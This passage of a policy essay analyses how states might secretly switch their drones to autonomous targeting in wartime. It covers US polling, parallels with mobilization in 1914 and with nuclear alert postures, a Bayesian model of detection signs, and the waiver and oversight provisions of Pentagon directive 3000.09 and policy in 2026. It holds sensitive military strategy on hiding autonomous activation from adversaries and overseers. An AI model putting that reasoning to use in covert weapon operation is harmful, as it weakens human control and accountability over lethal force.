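Leaders elsewhere have spoken more generally about an AI race. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", and the 2018 US National Defense Strategy, which listed AI among the technologies that would let America win future wars. Both statements show governments that do not want to fall behind, but neither is about lifting limits on weapons during a war. It is hard to find public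 statements by officials outside the United States that express the narrower fear of an adversary lifting those limits first. Officials who buy weapons also have a reason to stress how unscrupulous their rivals are, since it helps to justify their budgets.

### What polls and survey experiments find

The public also becomes more supportive of building these weapons when told that others are building them. In August 2018, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users in the United States whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty percent said yes and 39% said no. When the question added that adversaries were already developing it, 45% said yes and 25% said no.

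Gallup found a shift of almost the same size when it surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, this time about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported developing them and 48% were opposed, but if other nations developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Strong support about doubled, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

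These answers divide the public into roughly the same groups as the switching game. About 39% would build the weapons whatever other countries did, and 32% would refuse even if others built them first. Only about 14% seem to have the preference that the argument from fear requires, which is to hold back unless another country goes ahead. That estimate assumes that hearing about other nations made nobody less supportive. This group was still large enough to turn minority support for building the weapons into a majority.

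One weakness of polls like these is that the wording hints at the answer. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who found in 2013 that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, made a similar objection to an experiment by Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's update of its directive. When Horowitz asked people about the weapons without adding any context, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). He told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would or would not be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Carpenter argued that Horowitz had mostly tested arguments in favour of the weapons, and compared his method to asking people about torture after describing a ticking bomb.

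Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had wanted to find out whether context changes opinions, and that political leaders would supply such context in real debates. Carpenter's neutral question is better for finding out what people think is right. But a government that wanted to switch on autonomy during a war would hardly present the choice neutrally, so Horowitz's method is the better guide to what the public might accept then.

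Horowitz also said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In Gallup's numbers, however, opposition fell by only a third. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, link the stability of people's attitudes to moral conviction, which might explain why some opponents are so hard to persuade.

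National danger also raises support somewhat. In *Adopting AI* (2023), average support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for American national security. The kind of enemy may matter less. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The type of opponent made no significant difference, while the information about risk changed answers in similar ways in all four countries. Support was highest in China. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it does not contradict Gallup's finding.

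Evidence from a wider set of countries is consistent with fear playing a part. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, the United States and several European states. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. So were people who saw greater risks in AI. This surprised the researchers, who suggest it may reflect a sense that the technology is a strategic necessity. These are correlations, so distrust of Russia may just go along with other views that favour a strong military. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

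Most of these questions are about developing weapons, and people may want their country to own a weapon without wanting it used. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February poll by a Washington think tank, found that 21% of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. A month later, ARI (2026) asked 2,200 Americans whether an AI-powered system should need a human operator's approval to use lethal force. Seventy-three percent said yes and about one in eight said no.

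Together, these answers come close to a public mandate for latent autonomy, in which the state builds weapons capable of autonomy because it fears its rivals, but keeps a person in charge of them. The polls are a much weaker guide to what the same people would accept in a war, after hearing that enemy drones were already attacking without operators.

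## Why invisible activation differs from mobilization

A government that fears its adversary will switch on autonomy first also has to work out whether the adversary has already done so. European governments had a similar worry about mobilization in July 1914, but mobilization took weeks, filled the railways and was very hard to hide.

### Mobilization in July 1914

In peacetime the continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. Many of their wartime soldiers were reservists, who had done their military service and gone back to civilian jobs. To mobilize, a government called these men up, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train with their horses, guns and food. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, writes that armies could multiply their strength this way in two weeks.

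Germany's mobilization trains ran to a timetable that staff officers had spent a year preparing. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which Chicago Boyz (2018) quotes, puts the number at 11,000 trains, running ten minutes apart. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* puts it at 5,000 to 10,000, running twenty minutes apart. Once a government gave the order, the military took over the rail network and civilian timetables stopped.

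Delay seemed dangerous partly because the two sides mobilized at different speeds. Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 railway connections to the Russian border, while Russia had 13 to theirs, according to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014). Russia needed a month or more to assemble its army, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary. German planners relied on this difference and allowed six weeks to defeat France before turning east, so every day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited used up part of the six weeks (Sass 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). In late July, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the German chancellor that the military situation was getting worse by the day (Moltke 1914, *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise*). His French counterpart, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet that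 France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

The German plan also began with an attack. The army needed to capture the Belgian railway junction at Liège with its tunnels and bridges intact, which it could do only by surprise. A German mobilization therefore led almost directly to an invasion. Russian leaders insisted that their own mobilization did not make war unavoidable.

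The 1914 crisis moved from ultimatum to general war in 12 days. On July 23, nearly a month after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, began preliminary military measures on the night of July 25. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, and Russia announced a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary the next day. At 6 p.m. on July 30, Russia ordered general mobilization. Berlin heard rumours that night and had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning. By 1 p.m. Germany had ordered its own preliminary measures. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and invaded Belgium on August 4, and Britain then declared war on Germany.

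Schelling discussed the 1914 crisis in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in passages that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints. He described railways and reserves as a mechanism that was hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. A country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to launch one, so its neighbours could not distinguish a precaution from an attack. Russia had no safe choice. Full mobilization would threaten Germany, while mobilizing against Austria alone would avoid that threat but could not be converted into full mobilization, leaving Russia exposed if Germany attacked. Schelling thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow. If the main powers had been islands, he argued, an invader would have had to cross the sea against a warned defender,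 and governments could have waited more safely.

Some leaders hoped to mobilize in secret. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to begin general mobilization without a public announcement, partly to avoid making relations with Germany worse. But a government cannot call up millions of men without telling them, and the next morning the German ambassador came to Sazonov's ministry holding one of the red posters that summoned the reservists. Van Evera estimates that rivals noticed most secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so going first could gain a state at most two to four days.

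Intelligence services sometimes missed mobilizations. In 1912 Russian intelligence failed to notice that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia, next to Russia. The memory made Russian commanders less willing to wait in 1914.

### Whether mobilization caused the war

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* explains his view that nobody could stop a plan in motion without unravelling the whole process and losing an opportunity that might not come again. It also gives a rival explanation, that conflicting alliances brought on the war and the railways were only a catalyst.

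The best-known episode supporting Taylor's view came on August 1, when Kaiser Wilhelm II, in Berlin, asked Moltke to send the army east, against Russia alone. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. General von Staab, who ran the army's railway division, learned of this only after the war. According to HistoryNet, he was outraged and published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men in ten days. Staab was defending his department's reputation, but other evidence supports him in part. Moltke had cancelled the army's plan for a mainly eastern deployment in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), so the lack of a plan was a bigger obstacle than the trains. Austria-Forum's *The First World War* reports that Austria-Hungary could stop or reroute its trains without much loss of time until the fifth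 day. Ham writes in *War by train timetable* that stopping the trains was difficult but "not technically impossible".

Van Evera puts more weight on what leaders believed. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, but generals across Europe thought attackers would win quickly. If they had recognized this advantage, they could have let an enemy mobilize first without expecting disaster. He calls the war preemptive "in some modest measure".

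Historians still disagree about how far the military timetable overrode politics. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that mobilization cut short an independent peace process, because fear of war had started that process. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilization, he cabled Vienna at 3 a.m. on July 30 to demand that Austria accept a negotiated solution. Russia ordered general mobilization that afternoon, and time for talks ran out. Trachtenberg thinks Russia moved too fast and Britain, which might have mediated, moved too slowly.

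Dale Copeland, a political scientist, replies in the same forum that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. If so, the order in which states mobilized hardly matters. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* also puts more responsibility on Vienna and Berlin. Leaders in both capitals were willing to risk a European war, and the Austrians had ruled out a purely diplomatic success.

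Most of this evidence suggests that mobilization played a smaller role than Taylor thought. It left little time for talks and made governments afraid to wait, but it did not drag wholly unwilling governments into war. The same should hold for autonomous weapons. If governments in a crisis badly want to avoid fighting, the fear of acting second is unlikely to be enough to start a war. Bethmann's telegram also suggests that visible preparations can push a government towards negotiation, even as they push its generals towards war.

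### Alert missiles and abolished arsenals

Two possible nuclear cases are closer to latent autonomy, because a government would be restoring an ability it had chosen to set aside.

Some arms control proposals would take nuclear missiles off alert, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. In a crisis, a government might want to put the missiles back on alert. Schelling had long argued, for example in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), that arms control should leave retaliatory forces "less in need of striking quickly". He feared that separate storage would increase that need. An enemy could disable a missile by destroying it, its warhead or the transport between them, so the missile's owner would have more to lose by waiting.

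Some kinds of readiness also wear off. In 1966 Schelling wrote that an early missile might take 15 minutes or an hour to fuel and could not stay fuelled indefinitely. Leaders who had fuelled their missiles might have to use them soon or end up less ready than before. Bombers that took off on a warning and then turned back would land short of fuel, with tired crews.

Rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after worldwide abolition is a more extreme case. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalls asking in 1976 what it meant to say that India "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland had an army, and answered that it did not really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought it more useful to give a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while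 Schelling thought India might need a few weeks or less.

In a world without nuclear weapons, he argued, about a dozen countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding them. Every crisis would then be a nuclear crisis, because the first state to build a few weapons could use them against its rivals' facilities or to force a surrender. Governments could prepare in secret, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer.

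Alex Bollfrass of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that a few nuclear weapons are good for destroying cities but bad at defeating armies, so a state would gain less by rebuilding first than Schelling assumed. He argued that governments would weigh the costs before rebuilding. They would also be less easily alarmed, because they would have agreed to disarm only after relations had improved and they had set up a way to punish violations. His point about costs applies to almost any weapon, but his point about better relations applies much less to autonomy, since states already hold weapons with built-in autonomy while on bad terms with one another.

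The table compares these cases with the switch to autonomy. Some entries, especially for alert and rebuilding, depend on the method a state chooses.

| Step | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing in 1914 | About two weeks, or a month or more for Russia | High: posters, crowds and trains | Poor: halting midway risked confusion | Very high: millions of men left work and civilian trains stopped |
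| Returning nuclear missiles to alert | Up to an hour to fuel an early missile; probably longer to bring back stored warheads | Low for an electronic change, high if warheads leave inspected storage | Mixed: some missiles and bombers end up less ready than before | Moderate, plus the risk of attack on warheads in transit |
| Rebuilding abolished nuclear arsenals | Perhaps weeks for a prepared state | Uncertain: a state could hide material but might not hide everyone involved | Possible, but unlikely during a race | High: a broken treaty and possible attack on facilities |
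| Switching on weapon autonomy | Minutes if the software is on board, weeks or more if not | Very low when it happens, with some clues later | Easy for weapons in contact, impossible for those that are not | Almost no money, but more mistakes and friendly fire |

Changing a drone's targeting mode destroys nothing by itself, though switching on autonomy may look like the most dangerous step because it is the fastest and the hardest to see. Schelling's warning in *Arms and Influence* was about weapons that strike at once. If weapons can do decisive damage at the flip of a switch, he warned, a crisis depends on who first finds the suspense unbearable.

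Switching on autonomy is also easier to reverse than mobilization was in 1914. A unit that turns off its drones' autonomous mode is as ready as it was before, so leaders need not fight to avoid wasting their preparations. An adversary also has little reason to attack early to prevent the change, because a software setting usually has no physical target like the laboratories and material a state needs to rebuild nuclear weapons.

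Van Evera lists three things that determine how much a state gains by moving first: how secretly it can act, how much its action changes the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold. If any of them is zero, so is the gain. A state can switch on autonomy very secretly, but doing so may have only a small effect on the balance of forces on a slow front.

### What a sign is worth

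Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief after seeing evidence. Let *p* be the chance a government gave to its adversary having switched before it looked for a sign. Let *d* be the chance that the sign appears if the adversary has switched, and *f* the chance that it appears anyway. After seeing the sign, the government should put the chance at

*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the probability *p* that an adversary has switched on autonomy is 10%, so that 100 of 1,000 similar adversaries would have switched. A strong indicator that detects 95% of switches and gives false alarms in 5% of the other cases would flag 95 adversaries that switched and 45 that did not, so 68% of its alarms would be correct. A weak indicator with 60% detection and 30% false alarms would flag 60 that switched and 270 that did not, so 18% of its alarms would be correct.

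| Indicator | Belief before | Belief if the sign appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (95% detection, 5% false alarms) | 10% | 68% | Under 1% |
| Weak (60% detection, 30% false alarms) | 10% | 18% | 6% |

The posters of July 1914 were strong indicators of mobilization, but signs that an army has switched its drones to autonomous targeting are probably much closer to weak indicators.

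In the switching game described earlier, a state does better to switch once it puts the chance that its adversary has switched above 1/7, or about 14%. A government that put the chance at 10% would hold, while one that had just seen the weak sign would put it at 18% and switch. In 270 of 330 such cases, its adversary would not have switched.

The adversary can foresee this. Suppose it has held back, has looked for the same weak sign and has seen none, and so puts the chance that the other side has already switched at 6%. It must also count the 30% chance that the other side will see a false sign and switch because of it. Together these come to about 34%, far above 1/7, so the adversary should switch too. With the strong indicator, the total would be under 6%, and both sides could hold back. If neither side could see any signs, each would still put the chance at 10% and hold back, so a poor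 indicator can be more dangerous than none.

These numbers are invented, and the threshold of 1/7 assumes that switching second does serious harm. A state on a slow front that could notice a switch and follow it within a day would have a threshold of 78% and could ignore the weak sign. The calculation also assumes that the two sides are equally suspicious, which real governments may not be.

### No provocation and no reassurance

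Schelling noticed a tension in Cold War thinking about crisis stability. Governments wanted any urgent preparations to be unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also so visible that the enemy could see when they were not happening. In 2009 he judged that the consensus had favoured keeping mobilization to a minimum. Switching on built-in autonomy has the advantage of being unnoticeable, but this also means the enemy gets no reassurance when it has not happened.

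Rivals cannot respond to the activation of autonomy if they cannot detect it. Trachtenberg argues that German generals pressed for mobilization in 1914 largely because of what they were learning about Russian preparations. If Russia had been able to prepare unseen, they would have had less reason to press, at least for a while. A government that let a few air defence drones fire without human approval during a crisis might likewise protect its bases without frightening its neighbours. In a long crisis, this could prevent a chain reaction in which each side responds to the other's last step.

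The same invisibility prevents a restrained state from showing its restraint. Suppose its adversary initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the state has switched on autonomy, which is already above the threshold for switching in response. If the adversary looks for the strong sign and doesn't see it, its estimate falls below 2%, and it can hold off on switching. If it can look only for the weak sign and doesn't see it, its estimate falls to 16%, and it would still switch. Where there are no signs at all, nothing that happens in a crisis reduces the suspicion governments brought into it. This is dangerous only if the states lack even a little trust in each other.

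A state that learns it missed an earlier mobilization or activation of autonomy should put less trust in the absence of warning signs. Russia did so after learning it had missed Austria's mobilization in 1912. Similarly, if even one secret use of autonomous weapons came to light years later, an adversary could discount the user's future promises, including honest ones.

An invisible switch is also useless as a warning. Bethmann changed his mind in 1914 after Russia had done something he could see. Schelling wrote that some people thought bombers were more useful in a crisis than always-ready missiles because bombers could take off dramatically. He suspected that such displays would impress an enemy only if they were costly or risky. A government could announce that its drones no longer wait for operators, but an adversary could not easily check this, and a state that had changed nothing could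 announce the same thing.

Switching autonomy off is just as hard to show as switching it on. Schelling thought that people leaving their shelters would be a dramatic signal, either that the crisis was easing or that the country could no longer sustain its readiness. A government that returned its drones to human control would have no similar signal to send unless it gave others access to the weapons' records or hardware.

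Warnings matter most before a war starts, because once two armies are fighting, neither needs to warn the other that it is serious. Reassurance still matters during a war, particularly if both governments want to limit the fighting. An adversary at war also has more evidence to judge by than one in a crisis.

### Indirect signs

Radio silence is the most obvious sign that a drone's autonomy has been switched on, as with the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia. But cable-guided drones are also silent, as are drones flying to fixed coordinates and some that have lost their link after a pilot chose the target. An army could also hide the change by letting its drones keep transmitting.

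Wreckage is better evidence that a drone could operate autonomously than that it was doing so, unless investigators can read its targeting code. It is also available only after an attack, so it is of little use in a crisis before any shots are fired.

An army might notice enemy drones behaving differently. If they kept hitting moving vehicles at the same rate under jamming that used to stop them, software would be a likely explanation. The army could also put out decoys that an experienced pilot would recognise and count how many drones attacked them. But terminal guidance, better radios or new cable supplies could also explain the continued strikes, and tired pilots could explain the attacks on decoys. Several weak signs could still be convincing together, since with the numbers above, four or five independent ones would be about as strong as one strong sign. In practice they may not be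 independent, because heavy jamming causes lost signals, odd flight paths and wasted drones at the same time.

Purchases of computer modules, collections of images of enemy equipment and exercises without operators are visible before autonomy is switched on, but they show only that an army is preparing. Many armies have a reason to prepare without intending to switch it on first, so restrained states would show these signs too.

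Intercepted orders and informants may be the best evidence that a state has switched on autonomy. In 1914 the mobilization order had to reach millions of reservists. An order to use autonomous mode has to reach perhaps a few thousand crews, or fewer if engineers send it out as a software update. Some of those people could still talk. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower might stop a state from successfully hiding plutonium. But a single informant can be wrong or lying, and a government that acts on intercepted orders may reveal that it can read them.

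All these signs take time to collect, which weakens one of the reasons for calm on a slow front. A state can follow its adversary quickly only if it knows that the adversary has switched. With the earlier figures, a state on a slow front that could switch within an hour had almost no reason to go first. If it also needs a week to notice the adversary's switch, its threshold for going first falls to about 33%.

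Large gains are harder to hide, however. In the earlier jamming example, letting software take over after a lost link more than doubled each drone's value. An army under attack from such drones would probably notice its losses rising within days, even if it first blamed better pilots, and a gain too small to notice would do it little harm. But in a short battle between fleets, one side might have no clear sign that the other had switched on autonomy until it lost a ship.

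## How national rules and treaties allow changes in wartime

A government may be unable to see whether a rival's weapons still need an operator's approval, but it can read the rules the rival has published. The United States publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons in full, and that rule gives officials and commanders several lawful ways to switch on autonomy during a war. Other military powers publish much less. States can also withdraw from treaties, although treaties on the conduct of war are hard to leave once fighting has started.

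### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive sorts weapons mainly by how their users intend to use them. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It covers semi-autonomous weapons but exempts them from senior approval if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation.

The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. Weapons that choose targets under an operator's supervision are exempt when they defend a base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. They are also exempt when they protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, even if the attack is neither fast nor massed. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming are exempt too. All these exemptions apply only to weapons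 that target equipment, not people. The exemptions have grown since 2012, when the first version of the directive exempted defensive weapons only if they protected crewed bases and platforms.

All other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

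Approval covers a particular use. The officials have to approve a weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it against different targets or in a different environment. Combatant commanders need the same approval to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories. The table applies these rules to changes a unit might want in wartime.

| Change a unit wants | What the 2023 directive requires |
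|---|---|
| Let a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot picked before the link failed | No senior review |
| Let a ship's guns fire on incoming missiles unless the crew stops them | No senior review |
| Use the autonomous mode of an approved weapon, against the targets and in the conditions that the approval covers | No new review, but the weapon's doctrine and the rules of engagement apply |
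| Use that weapon against a substantially different kind of target | New senior review, or a waiver |
| Let a drone bought as semi-autonomous choose its own targets | Senior review, or a waiver |

The third row matters most for switching on autonomy quickly. If officials approved a weapon with an autonomous mode in peacetime, a commander can turn that mode on in war without asking them again. Outsiders cannot tell which weapons have such approval. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

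### The waiver

Any one of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The 2012 version seems to have required three officials to make the request together.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive did not allow the legal review to be waived, and the 2023 version has no such restriction. The change is probably smaller than it looks. The 2023 waiver covers the senior officials' review, including their check that lawyers have cleared the weapon, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews when they buy or modify such weapons. The waiver does not apply to that paragraph, to the testing rules, or to the requirement that designs allow appropriate human judgment. An official following the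 directive could therefore skip the senior review but not the tests, which probably take longer.

Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and the 2023 versions of the directive, so the deputy secretary can replace it as well as grant exceptions to it.

Congress has not tried to stop waivers, but it requires the defense secretary to report them. According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The rule also applies to any directive that replaces the current one.

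Two other laws require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If an army can switch its drones to autonomous targeting within minutes, Congress may not learn of the waiver until after thousands of attacks. Congress would receive no waiver notice if a commander used a mode that officials had already approved.

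Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, so one granted for an emergency could continue for years without further scrutiny. They suggest requiring the Pentagon to update Congress whenever a waiver overruns, and to report regularly on waivers with no end date.

### Lost links in the 2012 and 2023 texts

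The 2012 directive required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed or weakened, as they do under jamming, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone that lost contact with its pilot could finish an attack on a tank the pilot had marked, but it could not select and attack another.

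The 2023 directive does not repeat that rule but has a more general one. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator. A jammed drone cannot get input from its operator, so it should stop once it reaches one of those limits. But the rule does not forbid it to choose a target before then. The 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 version in also limiting area, since the earlier version mentioned only time.

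The omission makes little difference to drones that their makers intend to search for targets after losing their link. These drones have an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text they need senior review like any other autonomous weapon. The omission matters for drones that could search for targets but that nobody intends to use that way. The 2012 text required their designers to make sure that a lost link would not set off a search. Under the 2023 text, it is enough that nobody intends them to have an autonomous mode. These drones are now limited by their users' intentions rather than their design, and a war can change intentions much faster than designs.

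The 2012 rule was never an absolute ban, because senior officials could approve a weapon that broke it or have the approval requirement waived. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes no explanation for the missing sentence, but it reports Michael Horowitz's view that his team drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. A rule tied to one kind of failure on one kind of platform would fit badly with that aim. The current text neither forbids nor specifically permits a fallback to software, so an American commander whose drones keep losing their links has to rely on the definitions.

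### American policy in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable" and lines of accountability clear. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

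The 90 days ended on September 3, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (September 30, 2026) and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2) describe the Pentagon's drone plans without mentioning a revised directive, which is weak evidence that no new text was public by then. The law requires the Pentagon to notify only the defense committees, so a new version could exist for a while before outsiders read it. A new version could change any of the rules in the table above.

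Officials and critics disagreed over the summer about the risks of updating the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, who had warned of friendly fire and of losing access to allies' bases, gave the Pentagon until June 26 to answer more than half a dozen questions, including whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A defense official told NOTUS that the department makes sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the directive already maintains this. But the directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment. The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not mean manual control, and a 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

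How well the Pentagon follows its own rules in peacetime is a fair guide to how it might treat them under pressure. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, but a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that its AI weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow them (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

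In a memo dated November 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo still requires legal reviews and does not lift the limits on autonomy, but officials must now expect a report if they refuse a request and none if they approve it. The memo was a response to drones flying over American bases, so the pressure to loosen rules arose well short of a war between major powers.

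The new Autonomous Warfare Command may change who makes these decisions. Hegseth announced it on September 30 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with a target date of October 1, 2027. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Under the directive, the services develop and test weapons, and combatant commanders use them within the limits of their approval. A command that did both would experience shortages at the front and control the engineers who could fix them, so it could request a switch to autonomy sooner. The senior officials would still have to approve the switch unless the Pentagon also changed that requirement.

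Creating the command takes an act of Congress, but a memo that Vincent obtained says that if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo set a deadline of January 7, 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee to lead the command.

### Whether Congress might fix the rules in law

A statute would be harder to waive than a directive, because officials could set it aside only where Congress had allowed them to. In the summer of 2026, the House and Senate had different drafts of the annual defense bill for 2027. The House draft required the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft set out detailed standards but left out the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues thought it unclear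 whether the existing waiver would survive.

According to NOTUS, the Senate draft would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it does not specify what such judgment would look like. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. Liang expected the Senate's rules to face an uncertain path through the full Congress.

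Some senators wanted to tie the Pentagon to its older standards. S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, refers to the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later revisions to the plan would not change the law's meaning. Even supporters of stricter rules have not asked for less autonomy as such. Another Senate proposal, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, within a system of oversight.

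Putting the Pentagon's rules on autonomy into law would slow a wartime switch to autonomous operation but not prevent it, because a frightened Congress can act quickly. In 2001 it authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that even if Congress puts the rules into law, it might let the Pentagon keep some power to waive them so that they are not too rigid.

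### Limits set by a supplier

Software makers may set their own limits on how their products are used, and in February 2026 the Pentagon fought one company over its limits. On January 9, Hegseth had ordered the department to require suppliers to accept any lawful use of their AI models. In a strategy memo he issued that day, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

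Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already supplied the Pentagon and was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, but it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. This objection would weaken as the software improved, as would most of the reasons Ukrainian developers give for keeping a person in control.

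After Anthropic's refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The military did not stop using Claude at once. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the American campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February. People were still choosing whether to attack, so this use did not cross the line Anthropic had drawn.

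The June memorandum makes such a refusal less effective. It orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their buying procedures within 120 days so they can quickly adopt the best models from several companies. It also restricts suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A government with several suppliers can replace one that objects, and in wartime it would have more reason to do so and probably more public support.

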